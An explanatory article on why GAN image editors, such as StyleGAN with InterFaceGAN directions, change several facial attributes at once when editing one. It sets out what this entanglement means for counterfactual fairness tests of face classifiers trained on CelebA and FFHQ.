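# Why GAN image editing struggles to change one facial attribute at a time, and what this means for fairness testing of vision systems

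## How a GAN makes and edits a face, and what a fairness test needs from the edit

Fairness testing of vision systems checks whether software that labels people in photographs treats them differently because of features that ought not to matter. Much of this work concerns face classifiers, programs that assign a picture of a face a label such as "smiling" or "attractive". A tester can ask whether the label for a photograph would change if the person's hair were blond. Hair colour has no bearing on whether someone is smiling, so a change in that label would point to a fault in the classifier. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) asked questions of this kind about a smile classifier in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, as did Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) about an attractiveness classifier in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*.

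The answer requires a second picture that differs from the first only in the hair, and such a picture almost never exists. Both teams made one with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. But a GAN that turns hair blond may also add makeup or make the face look ten years younger, so nobody can tell which of these changes affected the classifier's output.

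### How a GAN learns to draw faces

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN. Its generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. That list is the latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Denton and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) presented StyleGAN, a face generator that uses codes of 512 numbers.

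The other network, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real training photograph. Training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of random codes, has the generator turn them into images, and adjusts the discriminator so that it scores real photographs higher and generated ones lower. Then it adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They write the contest as

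$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The left-hand term averages over real photographs and is highest when the discriminator scores them near 1. The right-hand term averages over random codes and is highest when the discriminator scores the generated images near 0. Training updates the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to decrease it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this contest has a single solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the training photographs and the discriminator's best answer is always ½. Real networks fall short of this. Later GANs, including the one by Denton and colleagues, often use a different scoring formula but keep the two-player arrangement.

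This formula has no term for hair or any other attribute, meaning a visible feature that an annotator or a classifier can label. Training rewards the generator only for realism, so the generator may use its 512 numbers in any way that produces convincing faces, and no single number has to control hair colour.

The formula also runs only from code to image. Finding the code that would reproduce a photograph of a real person is called inversion, and a plain GAN has no way to do it. Denton and colleagues had to train a separate network, an encoder, to estimate codes from images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already listed both missing parts as possible extensions in 2014: an extra input for the desired label, and an auxiliary network that predicts the code from the image.

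### A new blond face, or the same face made blond

It is easy to get blond faces from a GAN by generating a few thousand images from random codes and keeping the blond ones, but each image shows a different invented person. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes face generation, which makes a new face from random noise, from facial attribute editing, which changes one or more attributes of a given face and leaves the others as they were.

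Dash and colleagues put the same distinction into the notation of causal inference. Let $X$ be the image and $A$ the attribute. Picking blond faces out of a crowd means sampling from $P(X \mid A = \text{blond})$, and whatever usually accompanies blond hair in the training photographs comes along with it. A generator can also set the attribute regardless of its usual company, which gives $P(X \mid \text{do}(A = \text{blond}))$. Dash and colleagues cite an earlier system, CausalGAN, that could draw women with moustaches in this way. Those are still new women. The fairness test needs

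$$P(X_{A=\text{blond}} \mid X = x', A = \text{dark})$$

which is the distribution of pictures of this particular dark-haired face $x'$ as it would look with blond hair. A picture of that sort is a counterfactual image: the same face as it would look if one attribute were different.

Suppose a tester generates a thousand blond faces and a separate thousand dark-haired ones, and finds that the classifier labels more of the blond ones "smiling". If most blond people in the training photographs were women in makeup, most of the generated blond faces will be too. The difference could then come from the makeup, the sex of the faces, or real smiles being more common in one group. Editing the hair colour of each face rules out these explanations if nothing else changes. This can be hard to check, because there is no real photograph of the same person with blond hair to compare with the edited one.

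### Counterfactual fairness

The standard of fairness behind these tests comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who were writing about decisions such as insurance pricing and had no images in mind. Let $A$ be a protected attribute such as race, $X$ the other observed facts about a person, $U$ the background facts that nobody observed, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction that the same person would get if $A$ had the value $a'$ and the background $U$ stayed as it is. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every $x$ and $a$,

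$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. Both sides concern the same person, with the same observed facts $x$ and $a$. On the left the attribute keeps its actual value. On the right it takes the value $a'$, and whatever depends on it changes accordingly. The predictions must come out the same.

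This requirement applies to individuals rather than to group averages. Suppose editing one person's hair to blond changed the classifier's label from "smiling" to "not smiling", and the same edit did the reverse for another person. The overall rate of "smiling" would stay the same, even though the classifier had failed both people.

Kusner and colleagues also show why withholding the attribute from the predictor is not enough. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever using their race. Image classifiers all carry the same risk, since they receive pixels with no separate field for race or hair colour.

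Kusner and colleagues compute a counterfactual in three steps. They infer the individual's unobserved background from what they know about the person, set the attribute to its new value, and work out what follows. For a photograph, the inference step means recovering everything about the face that the edit should leave alone, and a plain GAN has no mechanism for this. Once the counterfactual image exists, the test is simple, because a trained classifier always produces the same output for the same image. The tester runs the classifier on the original and edited images and checks whether the predictions agree, which is how *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) measures counterfactual fairness.

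The move from people to pictures leaves two questions open. The first is what $A$ can be. Denton and colleagues report an objection by Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Emanuel Moss, who argue that race and gender cannot be switched in an individual while everything else about the person stays the same. Denton and colleagues accept this limit. They edit observable characteristics such as a beard or hair colour, and they chose not to edit any face along CelebA's "Male" attribute. This makes the edit easier to define, but it takes a further argument to turn a finding about beards into one about men.

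The tester must also decide what should stay fixed, including whether the eyebrows should turn blond with the hair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the definition has no content until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute, so the tester needs a view about which attributes influence which others. Some later work writes this down as a structural causal model, a graph with equations that describe those influences.

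### Why testers do not simply compare real photographs

The older and still more common method is the observational test, which collects unedited photographs, sorts them by attribute and compares the classifier's error rates between the groups. Its weakness is that a confounder, a feature that varies along with the one under test, may be the real cause of any difference.

Hair length is the best-known example. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains portraits of members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. In 2017, researchers ran three commercial gender classifiers on it and found much higher error rates for dark-skinned women than for any other group. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, found that very few of the men in these portraits had long hair and almost none of the light-skinned women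 had short hair. Comparing dark-skinned with light-skinned women in this collection therefore partly means comparing shorter with longer hair, and a classifier that uses short hair to identify men would produce a gap in error rates that appears to be caused by skin color.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, which showed the same pattern of errors on the parliament portraits. They then tested the classifiers on GAN-made faces matched for hair length, skin tone and gender. Short hair raised the error rate for women, while skin tone had a negligible effect. The portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training photographs, but the matched-face results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

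Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, cropped the hair out of the pictures and concluded that, contrary to the other team's finding, hair length was not the driver of the gap. They also shifted the colours to alter skin type, and found that it was not the driver either. The two teams therefore agree about skin but not about hair. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a classifier can use hair when it is visible and something else, such as makeup, when it is not. Muthukumar and colleagues did find that lip and eye makeup strongly predicted the answer "female". Neither team could have ruled out skin type by sorting the parliament portraits into groups without changing something in the pictures.

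Observational tests are still useful because they show how often a system fails on the people in the collection, who experience those failures whatever the cause. An edited pair is a narrower test of what the classifier reacts to. It can also reintroduce the confounder if the generator changes the jaw while lengthening the hair.

### CelebA and FFHQ

CelebA, one of two photograph collections that recur throughout this research, contains about 200,000 pictures of some ten thousand celebrities. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) released it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. A professional labelling company marked each picture for forty attributes, among them "Blond Hair", "Smiling", "Young" and "Attractive". Many studies use these labels both to train the classifier under test and to define attributes such as blond hair for the editing method.

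Each label is a yes or a no. Hair comes in every shade between dark and blond, so the company had to decide which shades counted as blond, and the CelebA paper does not explain how it did so. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, measured how much such judgements vary. They had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces within CelebA and counted how often the two images in a pair had different labels.

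| Attribute | Images on which two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with contradictory CelebA labels (of 5,068) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 |

The two annotators agreed on high cheekbones about as often as they would have by chance. Some labels are also wrong. Wu and colleagues examined 500 images that CelebA marks as bearded and judged that 39% showed no beard, though very short stubble explains part of the discrepancy. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) sorts the forty attributes by how much they depend on the observer, and classes smiling as objective, blond hair as semi-subjective and attractive as subjective. The annotators' disagreement over smiling suggests that even this attribute is less objective than its category implies.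 Because there is no fact about who is attractive, a classifier for "attractive" predicts the annotators' taste. A test can show that hair colour affects the prediction, but not what the correct prediction would have been.

Karras and colleagues released the other collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), together with StyleGAN, which they trained on it. It holds 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They are sharper and more varied than those in earlier high-resolution sets, but they reflect the biases of the site's users. When Balakrishnan and colleagues randomly sampled faces from StyleGAN2, the successor model, most looked Caucasian. FFHQ has no attribute labels like CelebA's, so editing hair colour in a generator trained on it requires labels from elsewhere.

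### Three conditions for a usable pair

A pair of pictures can show how a classifier reacts to blond hair only if the edit made the hair blond, changed nothing else relevant, and left a picture that still looks like a photograph to the classifier. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) measures similar conditions, which it calls effectiveness, minimality and realism, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies the same criteria to a newer kind of image generator.

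If the edit did not change the hair enough, an unchanged answer is no evidence that the classifier ignores hair color. The benchmark checks for this with a second classifier, trained to detect the attribute in the image. This takes little effort, but a checker trained on CelebA's labels may classify a face as blond partly because of other features that tend to accompany blond hair in that dataset. Human raters are slower but do not have that particular weakness.

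It is much harder to establish whether anything else changed. If the edit also adds lipstick, the tester will attribute the lipstick's effect to hair colour. An unintended change can also offset the effect of hair colour and hide it from the tester. "Relevant" here covers anything the classifier might respond to, and the tester cannot know in advance what that is.

Each available measure captures only part of what an edit changes. *Causal-Adapter* computes the distance between the original and edited images in a latent space, which measures how much the image changed but not what changed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compares pixels inside and outside the face. Over 480 pairs, the average difference was 0.141 inside and 0.022 outside, which is good evidence that clothes and background stayed almost the same. But an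 edit that aged the whole face by ten years could pass the same check.

Balakrishnan and colleagues removed the images that their raters thought were probably fake, but they warn that artefacts too subtle for people to notice can still alter a classifier's output. The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, so it does not show whether any single pair is realistic. To reduce the effect of artefacts, Dash and colleagues first run the original photograph through the GAN with no attribute changed. They then compare the edited face with this copy instead of the original, so any marks the generator leaves are likely to be present in both images.

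## Why a hair-colour edit changes other features

Editing one attribute with a GAN often changes others, a problem researchers call entanglement. This happens partly because blond hair appears mostly on women in the training photographs. Training against a discriminator also does not reward the generator for keeping attributes separate, and combinations of attributes missing from the photographs distort the latent space. If the face comes from a real photograph, converting it into a latent code changes it before any edit to the hair.

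### CelebA has few blond men

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used CelebA to study classifiers that fail on rare groups. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs show blond men. *ExMap* (2024) lists all four groups:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

In these photographs, about one woman in four is blond, compared with about one man in fifty. If hair colour and sex were unrelated, there would be about 10,200 blond men, more than seven times the actual number.

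An ideal GAN generator reproduces the distribution of its training photographs, including this imbalance, so one trained on CelebA would generate a blond man about once in 117 images. If it generated them more often, the discriminator could learn to classify blond men as probable fakes. The generator therefore produces few blond men during training, and the discriminator has few real ones to compare them with.

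Real GANs do seem to follow their data this closely. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, and used a classifier to score their attributes. The generator was trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), the longer version of this work, reports that correlations between attributes in the generated faces are very close to those in the training photographs. In both, for example, older men are more likely to wear glasses. Smiling and sex were unrelated in CelebA-HQ but related in FFHQ, so a smile edit could affect apparent sex in a generator trained on FFHQ but not in one trained on CelebA-HQ.

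Combinations that include a rare attribute are even rarer. In *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) generated about 100,000 faces with StyleGAN3 and labelled them with classifiers. More than 77% were labelled happy and around 3% angry, and less than 1% were labelled as angry women.

The shortage of blond men also affects the classifiers that testers use to find or check blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA. It classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, the group on which it did worst. Its accuracy on the training photographs was at least 99.9% in every group, so it had largely memorised the few blond men in them. If an editing method uses such a classifier to collect examples of blond faces, the classifier will miss many of the blond men, and the collection will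 link blond hair with women even more strongly than CelebA does.

### How a step towards blond hair changes the rest of the face

A small invented example shows how a correlation in the data becomes a side effect of an edit. Suppose a generator uses only two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which it draws independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the blondness of the face be

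$$b = z_1$$

and let its feminine appearance be

$$g = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$$

To make the hair blonder, the editor raises $z_1$ by 2 and leaves $z_2$ alone. Blondness rises by 2, but feminine appearance also rises by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. A face that started in the middle of the range for feminine appearance now looks more feminine than 88% of the generator's faces.

With 512 numbers the arithmetic is the same. An attribute direction is a direction in latent space along which one attribute grows stronger. Write $n_b$ and $n_g$ for the directions of blondness and feminine appearance, each scaled to length 1. A step of size $\alpha$ along $n_b$ changes $g$ by

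$$\Delta g = \alpha \,(n_b \cdot n_g)$$

The dot product $n_b \cdot n_g$ multiplies the matching entries of the two directions and adds up the results. Here it is $(1, 0) \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6$. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the edit has no side effect on $g$.

The dot product also equals the correlation between $b$ and $g$ across random faces, as long as the entries of the code are independent and equally spread. A generator that reproduces a correlation from its training photographs must then have overlapping directions. Shen and colleagues measured both quantities in Progressive GAN:

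| Pair of attributes | Dot product of directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Sex and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and sex | −0.10 | −0.08 |

The two columns agree well, so the simple linear model seems roughly right for this generator. Shen and colleagues did not measure blond hair, but we can roughly estimate its correlation with sex-typical appearance from the CelebA counts. If both traits follow bell curves, and annotators apply "blond" and "male" beyond some threshold on each, the four counts give a correlation of about 0.67. The 0.6 in the example is therefore realistic for this dataset.

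This is a problem for fairness testing. In the example, random faces with $b = 2$ score on average 1.2 higher on $g$ than random faces with $b = 0$, and the edit adds the same 1.2. The edited pair therefore differs in feminine appearance by as much as random blond and dark-haired faces do on average. The edit holds $z_2$ fixed, which removes the other differences between individuals but does not reduce this confounder.

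In the example, a cleaner edit raises $z_1$ by 2 and lowers $z_2$ by 1.5, which makes the hair just as blond but leaves $g$ unchanged. Shen and colleagues compute such corrections by projection, which the next section explains. But the corrected edit produces a rarer face. If it starts from the average face, it ends at the code $(2, -1.5)$, which is about a third as likely as $(2, 0)$, so the generator was trained on fewer codes near it.

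### Training does not reward one axis per attribute

Researchers call a latent code disentangled if it uses one number for hair, another for age and so on. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone cannot guarantee such a code, even when the attributes in them are uncorrelated.

Their theorem concerns a code $z$ with at least two entries, all independent of one another. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the latent space onto itself for which

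$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

and

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u$$

The derivative condition makes every entry of the new code $f(z)$ depend on every entry of the old one, so the two are completely entangled. The probability condition requires both codes to have the same distribution, so a generator can use either code and produce the same images with the same frequencies.

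Suppose a generator sets blondness, $b$, and feminine appearance, $g$, from two independent numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, drawn from the same bell curve. Generator A sets $b = z_1$ and $g = z_2$. Generator B rotates the axes, setting $b = 0.8\,z_1 - 0.6\,z_2$ and $g = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$. Blondness and feminine appearance are independent in both, and both generators produce the same population of faces. The discriminator receives only images, so it cannot distinguish A from B. Yet in B, raising $z_1$ by 1 adds 0.8 to blondness and 0.6 to feminine appearance. More photographs would not help, because the result holds even with infinite data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

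The theorem does not rule out methods that use labels. In generator B, someone who knows which faces are blond can find the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which changes blondness and leaves $g$ alone. Many methods for editing with a trained GAN look for such directions. If $f$ is curved, however, the right direction may differ from one face to the next. The theorem also does not rule out success without labels through luck or good design, since real faces may have some structure that a particular kind of network tends to learn. Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should state such built-in tendencies openly, because success without labels depends on them.

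They also tested how much those preferences help in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple objects, using six methods meant to produce disentangled codes. All six were variational autoencoders, which train a generator and an encoder together to reconstruct images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. A GAN might have scored differently on the same datasets, but the theorem applies to any generator with independent inputs.

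Training favours entangled codes over disentangled ones when the attributes in the data are correlated; otherwise it favours neither. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved that a model with independent latent numbers can match such correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled, assuming a smooth one-to-one correspondence between attributes and code. In CelebA, for example, 0.9% of the photographs show blond men. If one latent number controlled hair colour and another controlled sex, independent draws would make about 6% of the generated faces blond men. To remove this mismatch, training has to tie the two attributes together.

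Träuble and colleagues then measured the effect in 4,260 variational autoencoders. They used computer-generated or robot-arm images for which they knew every factor, and chose the training images so that two factors were correlated. In Shapes3D, for instance, larger objects appeared at larger viewing angles. Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors in the latent code.

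| Dataset and correlated pair | Score with strongest correlation | Score with no correlation | Typical score for other pairs, strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two motions of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large in Shapes3D and modest in the other two datasets, so the amount of entanglement a given correlation produces varies by dataset. The effect also shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens, with a Shapes3D score of 0.13 at the weakest correlation tested.

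Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to correct the trained Shapes3D models, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often separated the factors perfectly. This is hard to do with faces, because testers don't have photographs of the same person with only the hair changed. The team left open whether their results carry over to high-resolution images.

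### Missing combinations bend the latent space

Karras and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. StyleGAN's input codes fill a round space, $\mathcal{Z}$, without gaps. If the training set has no long-haired men, a chart of its faces by masculinity and hair length has an empty corner. The generator must still produce a believable face from every code, so it spreads the neighbouring combinations over the part of $\mathcal{Z}$ where long-haired men would have been. This bends the lines along which hair length changes and masculinity stays constant. A straight step that lengthens a man's hair can then cross those lines and produce a woman's face.

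In the two-number example, the side effect was the same for every face and grew in proportion to the step. In a bent space, the side effect depends on where the edit starts and how far it goes. For example, *InterFaceGAN* reports that turning a StyleGAN face to the side changed its skin colour when the edit went far along the pose direction in $\mathcal{Z}$, but not when the edit was small.

StyleGAN adds a second latent space, $\mathcal{W}$, to reduce the bending. An eight-layer mapping network converts the input code $z$ into another list of 512 numbers, $w$, and the rest of the generator draws the face from $w$. These new codes don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so $\mathcal{W}$ can be empty where the training photographs have no examples. Karras and colleagues expected training to straighten this space because they thought realistic faces would be easier to draw from a disentangled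 code.

They devised two measurements to check. Perceptual path length captures how abruptly a face changes as the code moves from one random point to another. If $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, the measure is

$$l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(z(t)),\, G(z(t+\epsilon))\big)\right], \quad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

where $d$ is a distance between images that approximates human judgements of similarity. In a bent space, features that neither end of the path has may appear and vanish along the way, which makes the path longer.

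To measure separability, the team generated 200,000 faces and labelled them with 40 classifiers, one for each CelebA attribute. For each attribute, they discarded the half of the faces that the classifier was least confident about. They then looked for a flat boundary in latent space that separated faces with the attribute from faces without it, and calculated how much uncertainty about a face's label remained once they knew which side it was on. They added this up over the 40 attributes and took the exponential, so a perfect score is 1. Lower is better on both measures.

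| Generator, trained on FFHQ | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN | $\mathcal{W}$ | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The clearest evidence for the mapping network comes from adding it to the traditional generator and changing nothing else. The new space $\mathcal{W}$ was better on both measures than the original input space had been, while the input space $\mathcal{Z}$ became far worse. StyleGAN's shorter path also depends on the random noise that Karras and colleagues fed into each layer to produce details such as individual hairs. An early version with a mapping network but without this noise had a path length of 446.2 in $\mathcal{W}$, longer than the traditional generator's, and adding the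 noise reduced it to 200.5.

Neither measurement tests whether editing one attribute also changes another, which is the fault that matters most to a fairness tester. A flat boundary may separate blond from dark-haired faces perfectly, but moving a face across it may still add makeup. Path length would not detect this if the makeup appeared gradually.

$\mathcal{W}$ reduces entanglement but does not remove it. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen and colleagues found an age direction in $\mathcal{W}$ that also added eyeglasses, although it was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction. Moving along it raised a classifier's age score by 0.54 and its eyeglasses score by 0.20, but its "male" score by only 0.03. The angle between two directions is a less reliable guide to entanglement in $\mathcal{W}$ than in $\mathcal{Z}$, because the coordinates of a code in $\mathcal{W}$ need not be independent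 or equally spread, and the fitted directions may be inaccurate.

Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, saw glasses appear on faces edited to look older, even after a projection had made the age and glasses directions orthogonal. They suggest this happens because older people in FFHQ tend to wear glasses and because a single fixed direction per attribute is too crude for complicated correlations. Later researchers found finer controls in StyleGAN's style space, $\mathcal{S}$, which the next section covers.

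Longer training may make entanglement worse. As StyleGAN's images became more realistic during training, its path length slowly rose. Karras and colleagues took this to suggest that greater realism came with more entanglement, and did not know whether this was avoidable.

### A real photograph changes before the edit

The tester knows the exact code for a face that the GAN made, but has to use inversion to find a code for a photograph. One way is to start with any code, compare the generated image with the photograph, adjust the code to reduce the difference, and repeat. In *InterFaceGAN*'s tests, this took about three minutes per image. A trained encoder took less than a tenth of a second but preserved the person's identity and facial details less well.

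Both methods only approximate the photograph. Call the photograph $x$, its estimated code $w$ and the edited code $w'$. The total difference between the photograph and the edited image is

$$G(w') - x = \big[G(w) - x\big] + \big[G(w') - G(w)\big]$$

The bracket $G(w) - x$ is the inversion error, which is present even without an edit. The other bracket is the effect of the edit, including any entanglement.

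*A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) gives two reasons for the error. The latent space is narrow compared with the space of all possible images, and GANs tend to leave out some kinds of image altogether. These omissions can affect the groups that a fairness test is about. When Shen and colleagues inverted photographs with Progressive GAN, the model tended to produce Western faces even for East Asian people.

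Dash and colleagues compare the edited face with the reconstruction $G(w)$, which excludes the inversion error but means the result applies to the reconstructed face. If inversion has changed a person's apparent ethnicity, the tester is measuring how the classifier treats a different group.

StyleGAN normally sends the same 512 numbers, a code in the space $\mathcal{W}$, to all 18 layers of its generator. Inversion can reconstruct an image more accurately by using a separate list of 512 numbers for each layer, 9,216 in all. This larger space is called $\mathcal{W}+$. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports that $\mathcal{W}+$ gives the closest reconstructions but worse edits than $\mathcal{W}$. Inversion in $\mathcal{W}+$ can produce codes unlike any used to train the generator, and the usual attribute directions may not work on them.

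*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) argues that researchers should judge inversion by how well the result can be edited as well as by how closely it matches the photograph. A perfect reconstruction alone only gives users the picture they already had. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports the same trade-off between reconstruction and editability.

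*Pivotal Tuning* keeps the code in $\mathcal{W}$ and adjusts the generator until it reproduces the photograph. The reconstructions are accurate and still respond well to edits, but *Robust GAN inversion* (2023) warns that changing the generator can degrade its images. Other methods pass spatial detail from the photograph directly into the generator's middle layers. *ReGANIE* (2023) notes that these methods tend to produce artefacts when an edit changes the shape or pose of the face. Changing hair colour should cause fewer of these artefacts than changing hair length.

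*SSI-DM* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. Settings that make the inverted image easier to edit also let it differ more from the original.

### Would better photographs be enough?

Adding photographs of blond men would weaken the link between hair colour and sex, and in the linear example the side effect disappears once the correlation is zero. But CelebA's forty attributes form 780 pairs and more than a trillion possible combinations. In a collection that balances hair colour against sex, blond hair may still correlate with lipstick or youth, and with features that nobody has labelled.

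An easier option is to show the existing photographs of blond men more often during training. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with classifiers, drawing equally from all four groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.8% to 83.3%, while average accuracy fell by two percentage points. A generator is likely to gain less, because producing a wide variety of blond men is harder than recognising them, and repeating photographs adds no new faces. To match the largest group, each photograph of a blond man would have to appear about 52 times as often as each photograph of a woman without blond hair.

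Some evidence suggests that generators can produce combinations of attributes that were rare or absent in their training images. One model trained by Träuble and colleagues could reconstruct objects whose size and viewing angle never occurred together in its training images. *SC2GAN* (2023) uses optimisation to find codes for faces with infrequent combinations of attributes, with little distortion. A GAN trained on CelebA may therefore be able to generate a convincing blond version of a particular man, even though moving his code in the ordinary blond direction also changes other features.

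Balanced data would also leave the other causes in place. The standard datasets for disentanglement research contain every combination of factors equally often, and Locatello and colleagues still found that the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point. Inversion would improve if the new photographs covered neglected groups, but a short code would still miss details of individual faces.

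How much new photographs can help depends on where a correlation comes from. *SwordBench* (2026) and *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) list how CelebA's attributes divide between the sexes:

| Attribute | Share of one sex among faces with the attribute |
|---|---|
| Moustache | 99.96% men |
| Necktie | 99.76% men |
| Lipstick | 99% women |
| Blond hair | 94% women |
| Grey hair | 85% men |
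| Eyeglasses | 79% men |

Moustaches and neckties have nearly the same figure, although the moustache figure is mostly due to biology and the necktie figure to custom. A generator learns both links in the same way. The figure for eyeglasses probably depends more on sampling, that is, on which celebrities photographers picture and whether they are wearing their glasses. The figure for blond hair has a mix of causes. Both sexes can be naturally blond, but more women dye their hair blond, and CelebA contains only famous people.

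Sampling correlations, such as the link between smiling and sex, are the easiest to reduce because a different collection may not have them. Links that come from custom will persist in almost any large collection of ordinary photographs, but researchers can break them deliberately, for example by photographing men in lipstick. Biological links, such as the one between sex and moustaches, are harder to break. Few photographs exist of women with full moustaches, so the generator would have to extrapolate. For some biological links, such as the one between grey hair and age, the tester may want both features to change, as a later section on causal graphs discusses.

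## Finding cleaner edits in a trained GAN: InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace

Most attempts at cleaner edits keep the trained generator and change how the editor moves the latent code. InterFaceGAN, by Shen and colleagues, finds one direction per attribute and corrects it for overlap with other attributes. Later methods adjust individual values inside the generator, recompute the direction for every face, or blend the edited hair into the original photograph.

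### Fitting a boundary in latent space

Suppose a tester wants the direction that makes hair blonder. The tester generates many faces from random codes and has a classifier score each one for blond hair. An algorithm then looks for a flat boundary in latent space that separates the blond faces from the rest. The attribute direction is the one perpendicular to this boundary, called its normal.

Shen and colleagues did this for pose, smile, age, sex and eyeglasses. They needed as many as 500,000 generated faces, partly because Progressive GAN rarely generates faces with glasses. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, since the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They fitted the boundary to 70% of these with a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two groups of points with the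 widest possible gap. Its inputs were the 512 numbers of each code, not the images.

Write $n$ for the normal, scaled to length 1. The boundary consists of the codes with $n \cdot z = 0$, and $n \cdot z$ is the distance of any other code from it, negative on one side. Shen and colleagues assume that the attribute's score is proportional to this distance:

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\,(n \cdot z)$$

The edit is then

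$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

which raises the score by $\lambda\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ lowers it. To check the assumption, they counted how often the side of the boundary matched the classifier's label:

| Faces generated by Progressive GAN | Pose | Smile | Age | Sex | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases not used for fitting | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 remaining faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

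A flat boundary separates the clear cases almost perfectly. Accuracy is lower for the other faces, partly because the classifier mislabels some ambiguous ones. But even when a boundary sorts faces well, moving along its normal can change several features at once.

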